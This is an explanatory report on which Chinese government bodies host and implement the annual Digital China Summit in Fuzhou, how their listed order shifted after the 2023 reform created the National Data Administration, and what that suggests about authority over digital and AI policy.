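# Who Hosts and Runs the Digital China Summit

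## The summit and the bodies that host it

The Digital China Summit is an annual Chinese government conference on digital policy and technology, held in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian province. It is named after "Digital China", the national programme to digitize the economy, government and society. Five bodies hosted the ninth and latest edition, on 29 and 30 April 2026: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the National Data Administration (NDA), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Fujian provincial government. The summit's official handbook, *数字中国建设峰会日程安排表* (2026), lists them in that order, as do its English website and the organizing committee's opening-day press release (2026). Earlier editions had different hosts, listed in a different order.

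### What happens at the summit

The summit has met in Fuzhou every year since 2018. It has the approval of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the body of senior officials that leads the Party between congresses. The Digital China Summit's *Summit Introduction* lists four functions. Ministries use it to announce policy on informatization, the official term for spreading information technology through government, the economy and society. Agencies, local governments and companies display their latest results. Participants exchange theory and experience in e-government and the digital economy. The summit is also supposed to build international cooperation around Digital China.

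The policy announcements set the summit apart from an ordinary trade fair. For the 2026 edition, the Fujian provincial government (2026) reported that twelve ministries and agencies, including the National Bureau of Statistics and the CAC, were presenting more than 30 policies, reports and standards. The organizing committee counts nearly 200 important policies since 2018, as well as more than 3,000 digital projects in Fujian representing over 2 trillion yuan of investment. These totals come from the organizers, and the investment figure does not separate money spent from money promised, but they suggest what a province hopes to gain from hosting.

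The opening ceremony and the main forum share a single two-hour session, scheduled in 2026 for the morning of 29 April. The handbook also lists 33 sub-forums, on subjects as varied as medical insurance, railways and the Party's discipline inspections. A year earlier, the Fujian provincial government (2025) had announced about 20. The exhibition, which the organizers call the "on-site experience zone", runs longer than the conference. In 2026 its dates were 28 April to 4 May, with public admission from 30 April and 56,000 square metres of core display space in five halls.

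The summit also has a competition, the Digital China Innovation Contest, which had fifteen tracks in 2026. Its finals began on 10 April, and some took place far from Fuzhou. Teams in the drone and low-altitude aviation track competed in Qingyang, in the northwestern province of Gansu. Telecommunications companies and Huawei hold their own large events during the same days.

### Hosts and implementing organizers

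Chinese event listings distinguish between two roles. The *zhuban danwei* (主办单位), or host, formally sponsors an event and lends it authority. The *chengban danwei* (承办单位), or implementing organizer, does the practical work for the host.

The Xuchang city government, in Henan province, sets out this division in its rules for trade exhibitions, *许昌市促进会展业发展暂行办法*. The host draws up the plan, coordinates the event and bears the main responsibility for it. The implementing organizer signs a contract with the host and takes on specific jobs such as publicity, security and transport. These rules illustrate the summit's arrangements but don't govern them. The China International Garden Expo is a closer parallel. Under the Chinese government's *中国国际园林博览会管理办法* (2019), the housing ministry and a provincial government jointly host the expo, and a city in the province implements it.

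The summit is organized in much the same way. The Digital China Summit's exhibition brochure for the seventh edition, *第七届数字中国建设成果展览会* (2024), lists three implementing organizers: the office of the province's Digital Fujian leading group, the Fujian internet information office and the Fuzhou city government. The Fujian provincial government is therefore both a host and, through its offices, an implementer.

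Individual sessions have their own hosts, which are easily mistaken for hosts of the summit. In 2026, Huawei and Peking University each hosted a sub-forum, and the payments company Ant Group hosted one with Zhejiang University.

English translations add to the confusion because English has no settled pair of words for the two roles. Some translators do distinguish them. For a 2026 side event that brought together investors and digital companies, Fujian Daily's *Digital Economy Innovative Enterprises Investment and Financing Matchmaking Meeting Held in Fuzhou* (2026) used "jointly hosted by" for the three bodies the Chinese handbook lists as *zhuban* and "organized by" for the provincial investment company it lists as *chengban*.

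Other texts use these terms more loosely. In early July 2025, the Fujian provincial government (2025) described a different conference in the province, the Digital Silk Road Development Forum, as "hosted by" an organization called the World Internet Conference and "co-organized by" the province. Later that month, a second article from the Fujian provincial government (2025) described the forum as "co-organized by" both, which gives them equal rank. Other texts also translate *zhuban* as "sponsor" or "joint organizer".

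"Host" can also refer to the location. The English introduction on the summit's website calls Fuzhou the "permanent host city", while the Chinese handbook uses only a verb meaning that the summit "settled" there. The Fuzhou city government, however, is not one of the five hosts. Where a Chinese version exists, the word *zhuban* or *chengban* usually shows who did what.

### The five hosts

**The NDRC** is a full ministry under the State Council, China's central government. It mainly handles economic planning, and the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) describes it as also responsible for industrial policies. Digital matters are one part of its wide remit, and under the 2023 government reorganization its teams for the digital economy and big data strategy were to move into the NDA.

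**The NDA**, which some English texts call the National Data Bureau, began work in October 2023. It also belongs to the State Council's side of the system, but one level down, with vice-ministerial rank and under the NDRC's management. The NDA plans Digital China and develops policy for data as an economic resource, including who holds rights in data, how companies trade it and how they divide the revenue. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, counted 21 policy documents on these and related matters since 2024 (Fujian provincial government, 2025). Inside Privacy expected data security and personal information protection to stay outside the agency's remit.

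The NDRC and the NDA share a senior official as well as a formal organizational link. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) lists Liu as a member of the NDRC's Party leadership group, the committee of senior officials that runs a ministry. Liu still led the NDA in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence* (2026). The first two hosts on the list are thus a parent body and its subordinate, so counting the five hosts as five independent institutions overstates the number of separate interests involved.

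**The CAC** is China's internet regulator. Cory (2026), *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, draws on work by the legal scholar Jamie Horsley, who describes the CAC as a "single institution with two nameplates". It is a state agency that issues regulations and penalizes companies, and it is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. It has full ministerial rank and formally comes under the Party's Central Committee, not the State Council. It mainly handles online content, cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and three laws that China enacted between 2017 and 2021 gave it a coordinating role over other agencies in these fields.

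The 2026 handbook of the Digital China Summit uses both of the CAC's names. Under its state name, the CAC is a host of the summit and of a sub-forum on digital government. Under its Party name, it is listed first among the "guiding" bodies of the Great Wall Cup, a cybersecurity competition for university students. Because the list of summit hosts uses the state name, all the hosts appear to be ordinary government bodies, although the CAC answers to the Party leadership.

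**The MIIT**, a State Council ministry with full ministerial rank, oversees industry, telecommunications, and the electronics and software sectors. Cory notes that it handles telecommunications licensing and has driven the standards that companies in its sectors use to identify "important data", a legal category that brings stricter duties.

**The Fujian provincial government** is the only local host. A province has the same rank as a ministry, so Fujian is formally level with the NDRC and above the NDA. It answers to the State Council and, like every local government in China, works under the Party committee at its own level. Its Digital Fujian programme dates back to 2000, and the summit's organizers present the province as the place where Digital China began, under Xi's direction when he worked there.

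Two other central bodies were hosts until 2024. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises the central state-owned companies, was a host from 2021, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which is responsible for research policy, was a host from 2022. Both report to the State Council and have full ministerial rank. SASAC was still involved in 2026, when it hosted the sub-forum on the digital transformation of companies, with China Telecom, one of the companies it supervises, as the implementing organizer.

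### What the order of names means

The order of names in a Chinese official list is usually deliberate. The China National Institute of Standardization's *党政机关公文格式* (2012), the national standard for the layout of Party and government documents, applies at every level of government and includes a template for the first page of a document that several agencies issue together. By convention, the lead agency's name comes first on that page.

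The standard does not cover lists of conference hosts, but the habit seems to carry over to them. The five hosts appear in the same order in the Chinese handbook, on the English website and in the press release, and that order is not alphabetical in English. The NDRC comes first, which suggests that it formally leads.

The vice-ministerial NDA is listed ahead of the CAC and the MIIT, which both outrank it, so rank does not explain the order. More likely, the NDA is listed with its parent, and the two come first because they are now responsible for planning Digital China.

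Power does not explain the order of the hosts either. The CAC is listed third, yet Cory quotes Rogier Creemers, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, who calls it "the world's most powerful digital institution". That is one scholar's judgement, and Cory cites it in arguing to a US commission that China's data policy is dangerous. But the CAC's coordinating powers are set out in law and do not depend on its place in the list. Cory also argues that the NDA's mandate to develop the use of data is subordinate to the Party's security interests whenever the two conflict. If that is right, the NDA, listed second, would have to yield to the CAC in some of the most important disputes.

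The NDRC comes first among the summit's hosts, but it hosted none of the 33 sub-forums in the 2026 handbook, while the NDA hosted four. The NDRC's closest connection to a sub-forum was through one of its subordinate centres, which was the implementing organizer for the NDA's session on cooperation with Southeast Asia.

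## How the list of hosts changed, 2018 to 2026

The CAC headed the list of hosts at the first six summits, and the NDRC and the NDA have headed it since 2024. SASAC and MOST were listed in some years but not others, and the MIIT was missing for one year.

| Edition | Dates | Hosts, in official order |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 22–24 April 2018 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Fujian |
| 2nd | 6–8 May 2019 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Fujian |
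| 3rd | 12–14 October 2020 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Fujian |
| 4th | 25–26 April 2021 | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, SASAC, Fujian |
| 5th | 23–24 July 2022 | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT, SASAC, Fujian |
| 6th | 27–28 April 2023 | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT, SASAC, Fujian |
| 7th | 24–25 May 2024 | NDRC, NDA, CAC, MOST, SASAC, Fujian |
| 8th | 29–30 April 2025 | NDRC, NDA, CAC, MIIT, Fujian |
| 9th | 29–30 April 2026 | NDRC, NDA, CAC, MIIT, Fujian |

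These are the dates of the conference, which lasted three days until 2020 and has lasted two since. Through 2023 the exhibition usually opened a day earlier and ran for about five days, according to the Chinese government's brochure for the seventh exhibition. Every summit was held in April or May except those in October 2020 and July 2022, both during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Six summits with the CAC first

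*Digital China Summit to kick off in Fuzhou* (Ouyang, 2018) lists four hosts for the first summit: the CAC, the NDRC, the MIIT and the Fujian provincial government. *China Electronics News*, a Chinese government trade newspaper, printed the same four in the same order in Chinese, so the order did not come from translation. The same list appears in the summit's introduction to the 2019 edition and in Xinhua's *3rd Digital China Summit kicks off in eastern China* (2020).

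English texts translate the CAC's Chinese name in different ways, which can make it seem that the lead host changed during these years. The 2019 introduction lists the "National Internet Information Office" first, and China Daily's *Fuzhou hosting sixth Digital China Summit* (2023) has the "State Internet Information Office".

SASAC joined the hosts in 2021, bringing their number to five. Xinhua's *China to hold summit on digital development in April* (2021), which the central government's website carried five weeks before the summit, lists SASAC between the MIIT and Fujian. PR Newswire's *The 4th Digital China Summit to be held in Fuzhou, Fujian province* (2021) lists the same five hosts in the same order.

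MOST joined a year later and was listed third. A press release, the Publicity Department of the CPC Fuzhou Municipal Committee's *The 5th Digital China Summit Opened in Fuzhou City, Fujian Province* (2022), puts it ahead of the MIIT, which had been a host from the start. The State Council's standard list of ministries also has the NDRC, MOST and the MIIT in that order. NPC Observer (2023), a website about China's legislature, explains that the State Council keeps SASAC separate from the ordinary ministries, in its own category as a "special organization". The middle of the summit's list therefore seems to follow ordinary government protocol, and a new host's position there probably means little.

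The CAC's position is harder to explain by protocol. Within the State Council system, it is classed as an administrative office, which under government regulations is only supposed to assist the premier. NPC Observer notes that the CAC, as a regulator, does more than this. Despite that classification, the CAC was listed ahead of the NDRC six times in a row, most likely because it was responsible for the summit's subject. Until the 2023 reform, its Party office had the job of drafting the Digital China programme.

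### What the 2023 reform moved

In March 2023 China's leaders reorganized Party and state bodies and decided to set up the NDA. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, includes the relevant clause and the official explanation of it. Premier Li Keqiang signed the proposal on 5 March. State Council secretary-general Xiao Jie presented it to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, on 7 March, and the NPC approved it on 10 March. On 16 March the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a wider plan that also covered Party bodies.

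In the Chinese government's text of the speech, Xiao asked the delegates to decide on changes to full ministries and left the NDA, as a lesser body, for the incoming State Council to approve, so the vote did not create the NDA by itself. The State Council announced its new structure on 20 March, according to NPC Observer. Under the government's full plan, central agencies were to try to finish their changes by the end of 2023.

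The NDA's remit had three parts. It would coordinate the basic rules for data, oversee the sharing and use of data resources, and plan Digital China, the digital economy and the "digital society". To do this it took over duties from two existing bodies. The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which is the CAC under its Party name, gave up five:

- drafting the programme for building Digital China;
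- coordinating the digitization of public services and social governance;
- coordinating the development of smart cities;
- coordinating the development, use and sharing of important national information resources;
- linking up information resources across industries and government departments.

The NDRC gave up four:

- promoting the digital economy as a whole;
- carrying out the national big data strategy;
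- building the basic system for data elements, meaning the rules for treating data as a factor of production;
- planning the layout of digital infrastructure.

Both lists end in Chinese with the word *deng*, roughly "and so on", so they may not be complete.

The NDRC formally lost almost as much as the CAC, but the duties of both went to the NDA, which the NDRC manages. NPC Observer describes agencies of this type as only "semi-independent", so the NDRC kept some control over the work it had handed down and gained some over work that had belonged to the CAC.

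Xiao also explained that the government would bring together duties for sharing and using data, but keep existing arrangements broadly stable for data security, the supervision of data in particular industries, informatization and digital government. There was some overlap, as the job of coordinating informatization in public services was among those that moved. Still, these limits help explain why the CAC lost first place but stayed on the list, since informatization and digital government are both among the summit's subjects.

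### The reform and the new order of hosts

The summit does not appear in the reform plan or in Xiao's explanation. The claim that the reform changed the order of hosts is an inference, and the timing is the best check on it.

The sixth summit opened on 27 April 2023, seven weeks after the NPC approved the reform. Xinhua's *China holds summit to boost digital development* (2023) still lists the CAC first and the NDRC second. China did not inaugurate the NDA until 25 October (Xinhua, *China inaugurates national data administration*, 2023). The next summit, in May 2024, was the first with the NDRC and the NDA at the top. The order therefore changed at the first summit after the NDA started work, rather than the first after the vote, as one would expect if first place went with the job of planning Digital China.

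The organizers' documents from the months in between are also consistent with this. The brochure for the seventh exhibition is undated, but it includes results from the sixth summit and gives a tentative date of mid-to-late April 2024 for the next one. It lists only the "hosts of previous editions", with the CAC first. Another Chinese government document from the summit's website, also written after the sixth edition, lists the hosts of the fifth and sixth summits but none for the seventh. The organizers were apparently recruiting exhibitors before they had a new list of hosts to publish. The summit took place a month later than the brochure suggested, although there is no evidence that the question of hosts caused the delay.

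Liu Liehong, head of the NDA, came closest to officially linking the reform to the change in hosts. At a press briefing on 10 May 2024, Liu called the seventh summit the first since the "optimization and adjustment of China's data work system", according to Xinhua's *Annual summit on China's digital development to be held* (2024). Liu was describing the summit's timing and did not say that the reform had reordered the hosts. But it is telling that the NDA's head introduced the summit this way, at a briefing where CAC officials had spoken in earlier years.

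After the summit, Xinhua, the Chinese government's news agency, called it a major measure for carrying out the Party and State Council's overall plan for Digital China. That purpose would help explain the NDA's place near the top of the list of hosts.

The reform is by far the most likely cause of the change in lead host, though the lead has changed only once in nine editions, so the timing alone can't prove the connection. The organizers might instead have moved the NDA up for 2024 only, because that year's theme was the value of data elements, which is the NDA's own field. However, data elements were also in the theme in 2021, when the CAC came first and the NDRC, which was then in charge of the data elements system, came second. In 2025 the theme shifted to intelligent technology and high-quality development, and the NDRC and the NDA stayed at the top.

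### The MIIT's missing year

The reform does much less to explain why the MIIT, which had hosted all six earlier summits, was missing in 2024. News reports sometimes shorten the list of hosts, so an omission in one report proves little. Xinhua's *5th Digital China Summit to focus on digital China initiative* (2022), for example, named only three of that year's six hosts. The evidence for 2024 is firmer because four sources give the same six hosts in the same order, without the MIIT: Xinhua's announcement before the summit, its Chinese report at the close, the Digital China Summit's English home page, and China Daily's *Seventh Digital China Summit kicks off in Fuzhou* (2024), which used information from the organizing committee's secretariat.

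The MIIT was still involved in the event in 2024. China Daily's *Resources ramped up to build 'Digital China'* (2024), a report on the opening, quotes Wang Jiangping, an MIIT vice-minister, on the ministry's plans for AI, cloud computing and big data. It also uses the ministry's figures for 5G networks.

The MIIT had also kept the responsibilities that made it a natural host. The 2023 plan removed none of its duties and transferred several to it from MOST, including planning high-technology industries and guiding high-tech development zones, technology services and technology markets. Xiao's assurance about the supervision of industry data also suggested that the MIIT would keep its role in that area. On this evidence, the MIIT should have been more likely to host after the reform.

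The MIIT returned to the list a year later. The DCS Organizing Committee's *The 8th Digital China Summit opened in Fuzhou, Fujian* (2025), a press release dated 30 April 2025, lists it fourth, between the CAC and Fujian. Neither this release nor Xinhua's announcement of the 2024 summit contains a reason for the MIIT's absence or return. The organizers may have wanted to keep the list at six names, as in 2022 and 2023, and dropped a ministry to make room for the NDA. This is a guess, and it would not explain why they dropped the MIIT and kept MOST and SASAC.

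### The arrival and departure of MOST and SASAC

The summit's themes don't explain why MOST became a host in 2022. That year's theme, about innovation driving change, suits a ministry for research policy, but MOST was not a host in 2020, when the summit had a very similar theme about innovation driving digital transformation.

MOST's departure in 2025 has a more plausible background. Besides the work that went to the MIIT, the ministry lost responsibility for technology in agriculture and social development and for recruiting foreign experts. It also stopped reviewing and managing individual research projects. *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, a translation from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, refers to a "weakened" ministry in its introduction. A ministry with less to do in applied technology might well drop out of a summit on that subject. The MIIT, which had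 inherited part of its work, was a host again in 2025.

One difficulty with this account is that MOST did not clearly lose standing in 2023. It kept responsibility for basic research, the national laboratories and major science projects, and became the working office of a new Party commission on science and technology. Official texts refer to strengthening its role in strategy and coordination.

The timing also counts against the 2023 reform as the reason for MOST's departure. Central agencies were supposed to finish their changes by the end of 2023, yet in May 2024 MOST was a host and the MIIT was not, even though the reform was meant to move work from MOST to the MIIT. A slow handover could account for the delay. NPC Observer notes that each agency needed new rules on its functions and staffing after the reform, and that the authorities would not publish all of them. MOST's losses in 2023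 are therefore only a possible cause of its departure, which the organizing committee's 2025 release does not explain.

There is even less evidence for why SASAC became a host in 2021. State-owned companies had taken part in the summit well before then. At the first exhibition, in 2018, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group presented eleven new products at an event attended by Liu Liehong, then its general manager. The companies' participation gave SASAC a reason to be a host, but it doesn't explain why SASAC became one in 2021 rather than in 2018.

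The 2023 reform plan took only one duty from SASAC, responsibility for Party work in national trade associations and chambers of commerce, which has no obvious connection with digital policy. SASAC left the list of hosts two years later, again without an official reason, though it still takes part in the summit.

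## Who sets the programme and who does the work

The people who speak for the summit changed in 2024, along with the list of hosts. The NDA took over the press briefing and the annual report on Digital China, and a vice-premier replaced the Party's publicity chief as the main speaker at the opening. The practical work stayed with Fujian and its cities, though a provincial data agency now handles much of it.

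### The press briefing

A few weeks before the summit, officials usually describe the plans at a news conference of the State Council Information Office, the central government's press office. In 2018 Ouyang quoted Zhuang Rongwen, then a deputy head of the CAC, on the plans for the first summit. Yang Xiaowei, another CAC deputy head, spoke at the 2019 news conference (Ouyang and Liu, 2019, *Smart society key to growth, says cyberspace official*). Yang spoke again at the 2020 news conference, when Zhao Long, a vice-governor of Fujian, described the exhibition. Xinhua's *China to hold summit on digital transformation* (2020) quotes both men.

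Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, gave the briefing in May 2024 and again on 24 March 2026. The presenter's rank barely changed, because a deputy head of the CAC and the head of the vice-ministerial NDA are at about the same level. But the briefing also lets the presenter's agency promote its own work. In 2019 Yang talked about preparing for commercial 5G and a newer version of the internet protocol. In 2026, as Xinhua's *9th Digital China Summit to spotlight achievements, tech advancements, ecosystem development* (2026) reports, Liu talked about China's rapidly growing use of AI and the NDA's plans to supply data for it.

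### The Digital China Development Report

The summit's best-known publication is a yearly report on the state of Digital China, which covers the previous calendar year. The CAC released the first one, on 2017, at the main forum in 2018. It also issued the next four:

- the report on 2018, as Yao, Zhang and Yu (2019) describe;
- the report on 2019, which Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, attributes to the CAC;
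- the report on 2020, covered in China Daily's *Digital economy key for nation's development* (2021);
- the report on 2021, covered by the state broadcaster CGTN (2022).

The report on 2022 was on the programme of the April 2023 summit. The NDA did not yet exist, so the CAC very probably issued that report too.

The handover came in 2024. China Daily names the NDA as publisher of the report on 2023, which came out on the opening day of the 2024 summit. *Seven Years of Development*, a retrospective on the event's website, describes that summit as the first since the NDA was established. The NDA also released the report on 2025, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026).

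The agency that issues the report has some say over what it measures. The CAC's report on 2018 ranked the provinces on informatization, using criteria that included cybersecurity, infrastructure and the information technology industry. *《数字中国建设发展报告(2018年)》发布* (陈, 2019) lists the top ten, with Beijing first and Fujian sixth. The NDA put more weight on data. Its first report estimated that China produced 32.85 zettabytes of data in 2023 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). A separate national survey of data resources came out at the same summit.

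When the NDA took over as issuer, it kept at least one of the CAC's headline figures, the core digital industries' share of GDP. The CAC put this share at 7.8% in 2020, and the NDA put it at about 10% in 2023.

### The opening speaker and the theme

The table lists a leading speaker at each opening ceremony and a shortened version of each theme.

| Year | Leading speaker at the opening | Theme |
|---|---|---|
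| 2018 | Huang Kunming, Party publicity chief | Informatization driving modernization |
| 2019 | Huang Kunming | New growth through informatization |
| 2020 | Zhuang Rongwen, CAC director | Innovation driving digital transformation |
| 2021 | Huang Kunming | Data elements and a new journey for Digital China |
| 2022 | Huang Kunming, by video | Innovation driving change |
| 2023 | Li Shulei, Party publicity chief | Digital China and Chinese modernization |
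| 2024 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | The value of data elements |
| 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier | Intelligent technology and high-quality development |
| 2026 | Ding Xuexiang, vice-premier | Innovation in digital and intelligent technology |

The 2020 entry is the least certain. Xinhua Silk Road, a news service for the Belt and Road Initiative, reports that Zhuang spoke at that year's opening, but someone more senior may have spoken too.

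The switch from publicity chiefs to vice-premiers closely matches the change of lead host. According to a Chinese government newspaper's account of the 2023 opening, Zhuang, the head of the CAC, was also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department. This made him a deputy to Li Shulei, that year's main speaker. The vice-premiers belong to the State Council, which is also above the NDRC and the NDA. In both periods, the main speaker usually came from the same side of the system as the lead host.

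The timing fits too, as the first vice-premier spoke at the first summit after the NDA began work.

It is less clear whether the summit gained political standing. Ding sits on the Standing Committee of the Political Bureau, the Party's highest leadership body, while Huang and Li were ordinary members of the Political Bureau. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) confirms that Ding returned in 2026. But Zhang, whose speech the Fujian Provincial Government (2025) reported, is not on the Standing Committee.

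Officials from bodies other than the lead host also speak at the summit. In 2018, when the CAC led, MIIT vice-minister Chen Zhaoxiong gave an opening address and chaired the main forum, according to a Chinese government trade newspaper. In 2023, officials from MOST, the MIIT and SASAC all spoke.

The themes are weaker evidence that the change of hosts mattered. Informatization, the CAC's traditional subject, last appeared in the theme in 2019, four years before the reform. The themes also reflect current national slogans. The full 2024 theme included "new quality productive forces", an official phrase for growth based on advanced technology. The 2026 theme uses *shuzhi* (数智), a Chinese blend of "digital" and "intelligent" that Xinhua's English version translates as just "digital". The CAC might well have chosen a similar theme, given how much attention AI was getting everywhere by then.

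### Liu Liehong's path to the NDA

Liu had attended the summit in several roles before presenting it. In 2018 Liu was general manager of a state-owned electronics group. According to a Chinese government trade newspaper, Liu gave an opening address as a vice-minister of the MIIT at the third summit in October 2020, speaking mainly about broadband and 5G networks.

In April 2023 Liu, by then chairman of the state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom, was among the business guests who met Fujian's leaders during the sixth summit. The leaders included Zhao Long, who had helped present the 2020 event and was now governor. A year later Liu presented the summit on behalf of its new lead agencies.

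Liu's career is only one case, but it makes the change of hosts look less like a takeover by outsiders. Before becoming head of the NDA, Liu already knew the event from working at a company and at another of the hosts, and had dealt with the province that runs much of it.

### Who ran the sessions in 2026

The Chinese government handbook for 2026 describes 33 sub-forums, 5 special meetings, and 15 exchanges and seminars, and names the host of each of these 53 sessions. The NDA hosted eight, the MIIT six, and the CAC and the Fujian government two each. Some of these were joint, such as a sub-forum on AI agents hosted by the CAC and the MIIT, and a meeting on clusters of digital companies hosted by the NDA and the MIIT. The NDRC hosted none in its own name, but the State Information Center, a research body under it, hosted an exchange on data and computing.

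The five summit hosts ran only 16 of the 53 sessions, so the summit is partly a venue where other organizations hold sessions on their own subjects. For instance, the housing ministry hosted a sub-forum on digital construction, and State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, hosted one on energy.

Companies have become prominent among these session hosts. fznews' *From Participants to Drivers* (2026), an article from a Fuzhou news site, reports that companies hosted over 55% of the sub-forums, a record. However, it counts 23 sub-forums, while the handbook lists 33, of which companies hosted 13, alone or with partners. Thirteen is 57% of 23, which may explain the article's figure, but only 39% of 33. The article also reports that 2026 was the first year in which private companies, including Huawei and Ant Group, hosted sub-forums. Most of the other company hosts were large state-owned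 groups, so the programme remained closely tied to the state even as companies took a larger role.

The implementing organizers of these sessions overlap more than the hosts do. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the MIIT, helped implement the CAC's sub-forum on digital government, the joint one on AI agents and two of the NDA's four.

Fujian's departments also helped to implement sub-forums. At six of them, on subjects such as sport, medical insurance and the weather, a central agency hosted or co-hosted and its Fujian counterpart helped to organize the session. The Fujian government hosted a separate sub-forum about the province, which its data administration helped to implement.

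### Fujian's organizers, old and new

The Fuzhou city government has been the most consistent of the summit's implementing organizers. PR Newswire said in 2021 that it organized the event on the ground with other authorities, and a Chinese government newspaper described it in the same role in 2024. The brochure for the seventh exhibition listed two provincial offices alongside it, one for Digital Fujian and one for internet information. The 2026 handbook's introduction names the hosts but no implementing organizers for the summit as a whole.

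In 2019 the innovation contest's sponsors included the office of the Digital Fujian leading group, the provincial industry department and the Fuzhou city government, according to Digital China Summit's *18 Teams to Attend the Final of Digital China Innovation Contest, 2019* (2019). By 2026 the summit's organizing committee was the host. The implementing organizers were the Fujian data administration, in place of the Digital Fujian office, the provincial industry department, one other provincial-level agency, and the governments of Fuzhou and three more cities, Zhangzhou, Sanming and Longyan.

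The mix of local bodies involved in the summit seems to have changed in a similar way. In 2018 the roughly 800 participants included the heads of provincial internet departments, the CAC's local counterparts, from across China. In 2026 data departments handled part of the preparations in Fujian.

On 18 March 2026, for example, the Fujian data administration sent a letter asking for lists of business opportunities for the ninth summit, citing the NDA's requirements as a reason. The lists were for a scheme called *jiebang guashuai* (揭榜挂帅), in which an organization posts a problem publicly and whoever can solve it takes the job.

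The letter went to 29 provincial bodies, including the courts and the forestry bureau, as well as to companies and the data departments of Fujian's cities. The provincial bodies had to collect "application scenarios", meaning places in public services or industry where a company could try out digital technology. Each city had to send 8 to 15 of these, plus the same number of projects that needed investors and of needs reported by local companies. The nine cities and the Pingtan development zone would together send 240 to 450 entries, not counting those from the provincial bodies.

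Everyone had less than three weeks, until 5 April. The data administration would then select the best entries, publish them at the summit and match them with companies and investors. In this case the NDA asked for the work, the cities and departments supplied the material, and the province decided what to include. The provincial counterparts of the CAC and the NDRC were not among the 29 bodies.

The letter also fits the plans Liu announced in Beijing six days later, which included a new "industry matchmaking hub" to connect innovations with market demand. Fujian's lists may have been meant for this hub, although the letter does not mention it.

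### What Fujian gains

The summit gives Fujian political recognition. In a letter to the first summit, Xi Jinping recalled deciding on "Digital Fujian" in 2000 and praised the province's later progress in e-government and the digital economy. Few other provinces could cite such a letter from China's leader, and the letter may also help explain why the summit stayed in Fuzhou when its lead host changed.

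Fujian also uses the summit to attract investment. In January 2026 its data administration and several of its cities promoted the event in Chengdu, in western China, where the cities took turns presenting investment opportunities (fznews' *The 9th Digital China Summit Promotes Exhibition and Investment in Chengdu* (2026)). Each summit then produces a batch of signed projects:

| Summit | Projects signed | Total value (billion yuan) |
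|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 426 | 331.6 |
| 2022 | 565 | 299 |
| 2024 | 421 | 203 |
| 2025 | 455 | 228 |

The 2022 figures are from China Daily's *Digital China Summit powers down in Fuzhou* (2022) and the 2025 figures are from the Fujian Provincial Government (2025). The value was lower in the two years after the change of hosts than in the two earlier years, but the number of projects in 2024 was almost the same as in 2020. With so few years to compare, and so many other influences on investment, the figures are weak evidence about the effect of the new hosts.

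Signed value is also only what the parties say a project will cost, and they may spend the money over many years, or never. According to the retrospective published before the 2025 summit, the first seven summits helped implement projects worth over 1.8 trillion yuan. A year later, the organizers put the total at over 2 trillion. The increase is close to the 228 billion yuan signed in 2025, which suggests that the organizers add each year's signings to the total whether or not the projects have been built.

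Fuzhou's share of the 1.8 trillion yuan was more than 700 billion, from nearly 800 projects. The retrospective also reports that the city's digital economy grew from 280 billion yuan in 2018 to 790 billion in 2024. The summit may have contributed, but the digital economy was growing across China over the same period, and the retrospective does not separate the summit's effect from the national trend.

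At Fuzhou's own ceremony in 2026, the parties signed 22 projects worth 19 billion yuan, according to Fuzhou Daily's *Fuzhou Inks 22 Key Digital Economy Projects Worth RMB 19 Billion* (2026). The city's 2024 ceremony covered 32 projects worth 59.4 billion yuan. The two totals may not be comparable, because the 2026 projects were only a "representative" selection.

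## What the host list shows about authority over AI

Since 2024, economic planners have headed the list of summit hosts in place of the CAC. For AI, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports a narrow reading of this change, in which the NDRC and the NDA gained a set of planning duties and the CAC kept its power to regulate. The CAC still writes and enforces the binding rules. There is less support for the broader reading that authority over digital policy has shifted from a security-minded Party regulator to the planning side of the state. But the NDRC has become much more important in AI policy, for reasons that have little to do with the summit.

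### What observers expected in 2023

The broad reading began as a judgement about how far the CAC's remit had spread. In March 2023, The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau* said the CAC had moved beyond online content and cybersecurity into digital development, including rural digitization. It argued that the reform "pushes back on the CAC's ever-expanding policy scope". It also said that putting security first had economic costs. After the Data Security Law came into force in 2021, Chinese companies that supply metals to electronics makers grew wary of sharing information with customers abroad, which made it harder to plan production and comply with environmental rules.

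The AI rules China issued in July 2023 also suggested that the NDRC was gaining influence. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the CAC as the dominant technology regulator from 2020 to late 2022. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, just as China's economy was slowing sharply, and China's leaders became more willing to give up some control in order to catch up. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules that would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were milder. The NDRC signed them second, after the CAC and before five other agencies. Carnegie treats the order of signatures on major regulations as one measure of influence in the Chinese system.

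Some observers expected the NDA to become a powerful regulator in its own right. The Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes National Data Bureau* summarized a forecast by the *Wall Street Journal*, which called the NDA the top data regulator and expected it to decide whether multinational companies could send data out of China. The *Journal* thought the NDA might also set rules on how companies collect and share data, and investigate what Chinese companies share with foreign ones. The NDA would then have taken over much of the CAC's core work.

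*A dedicated data regulator* (2023), by the research firm Trivium China, listed planning jobs that would move to the NDA but predicted that data security would stay "firmly in CAC's territory". The China Project saw the reform as a pushback against the CAC, but agreed on this point, noting that the CAC would still lead cybersecurity reviews and the supervision of data transfers abroad. The two readings don't fully conflict, since the CAC could lose some of its range and keep its main powers.

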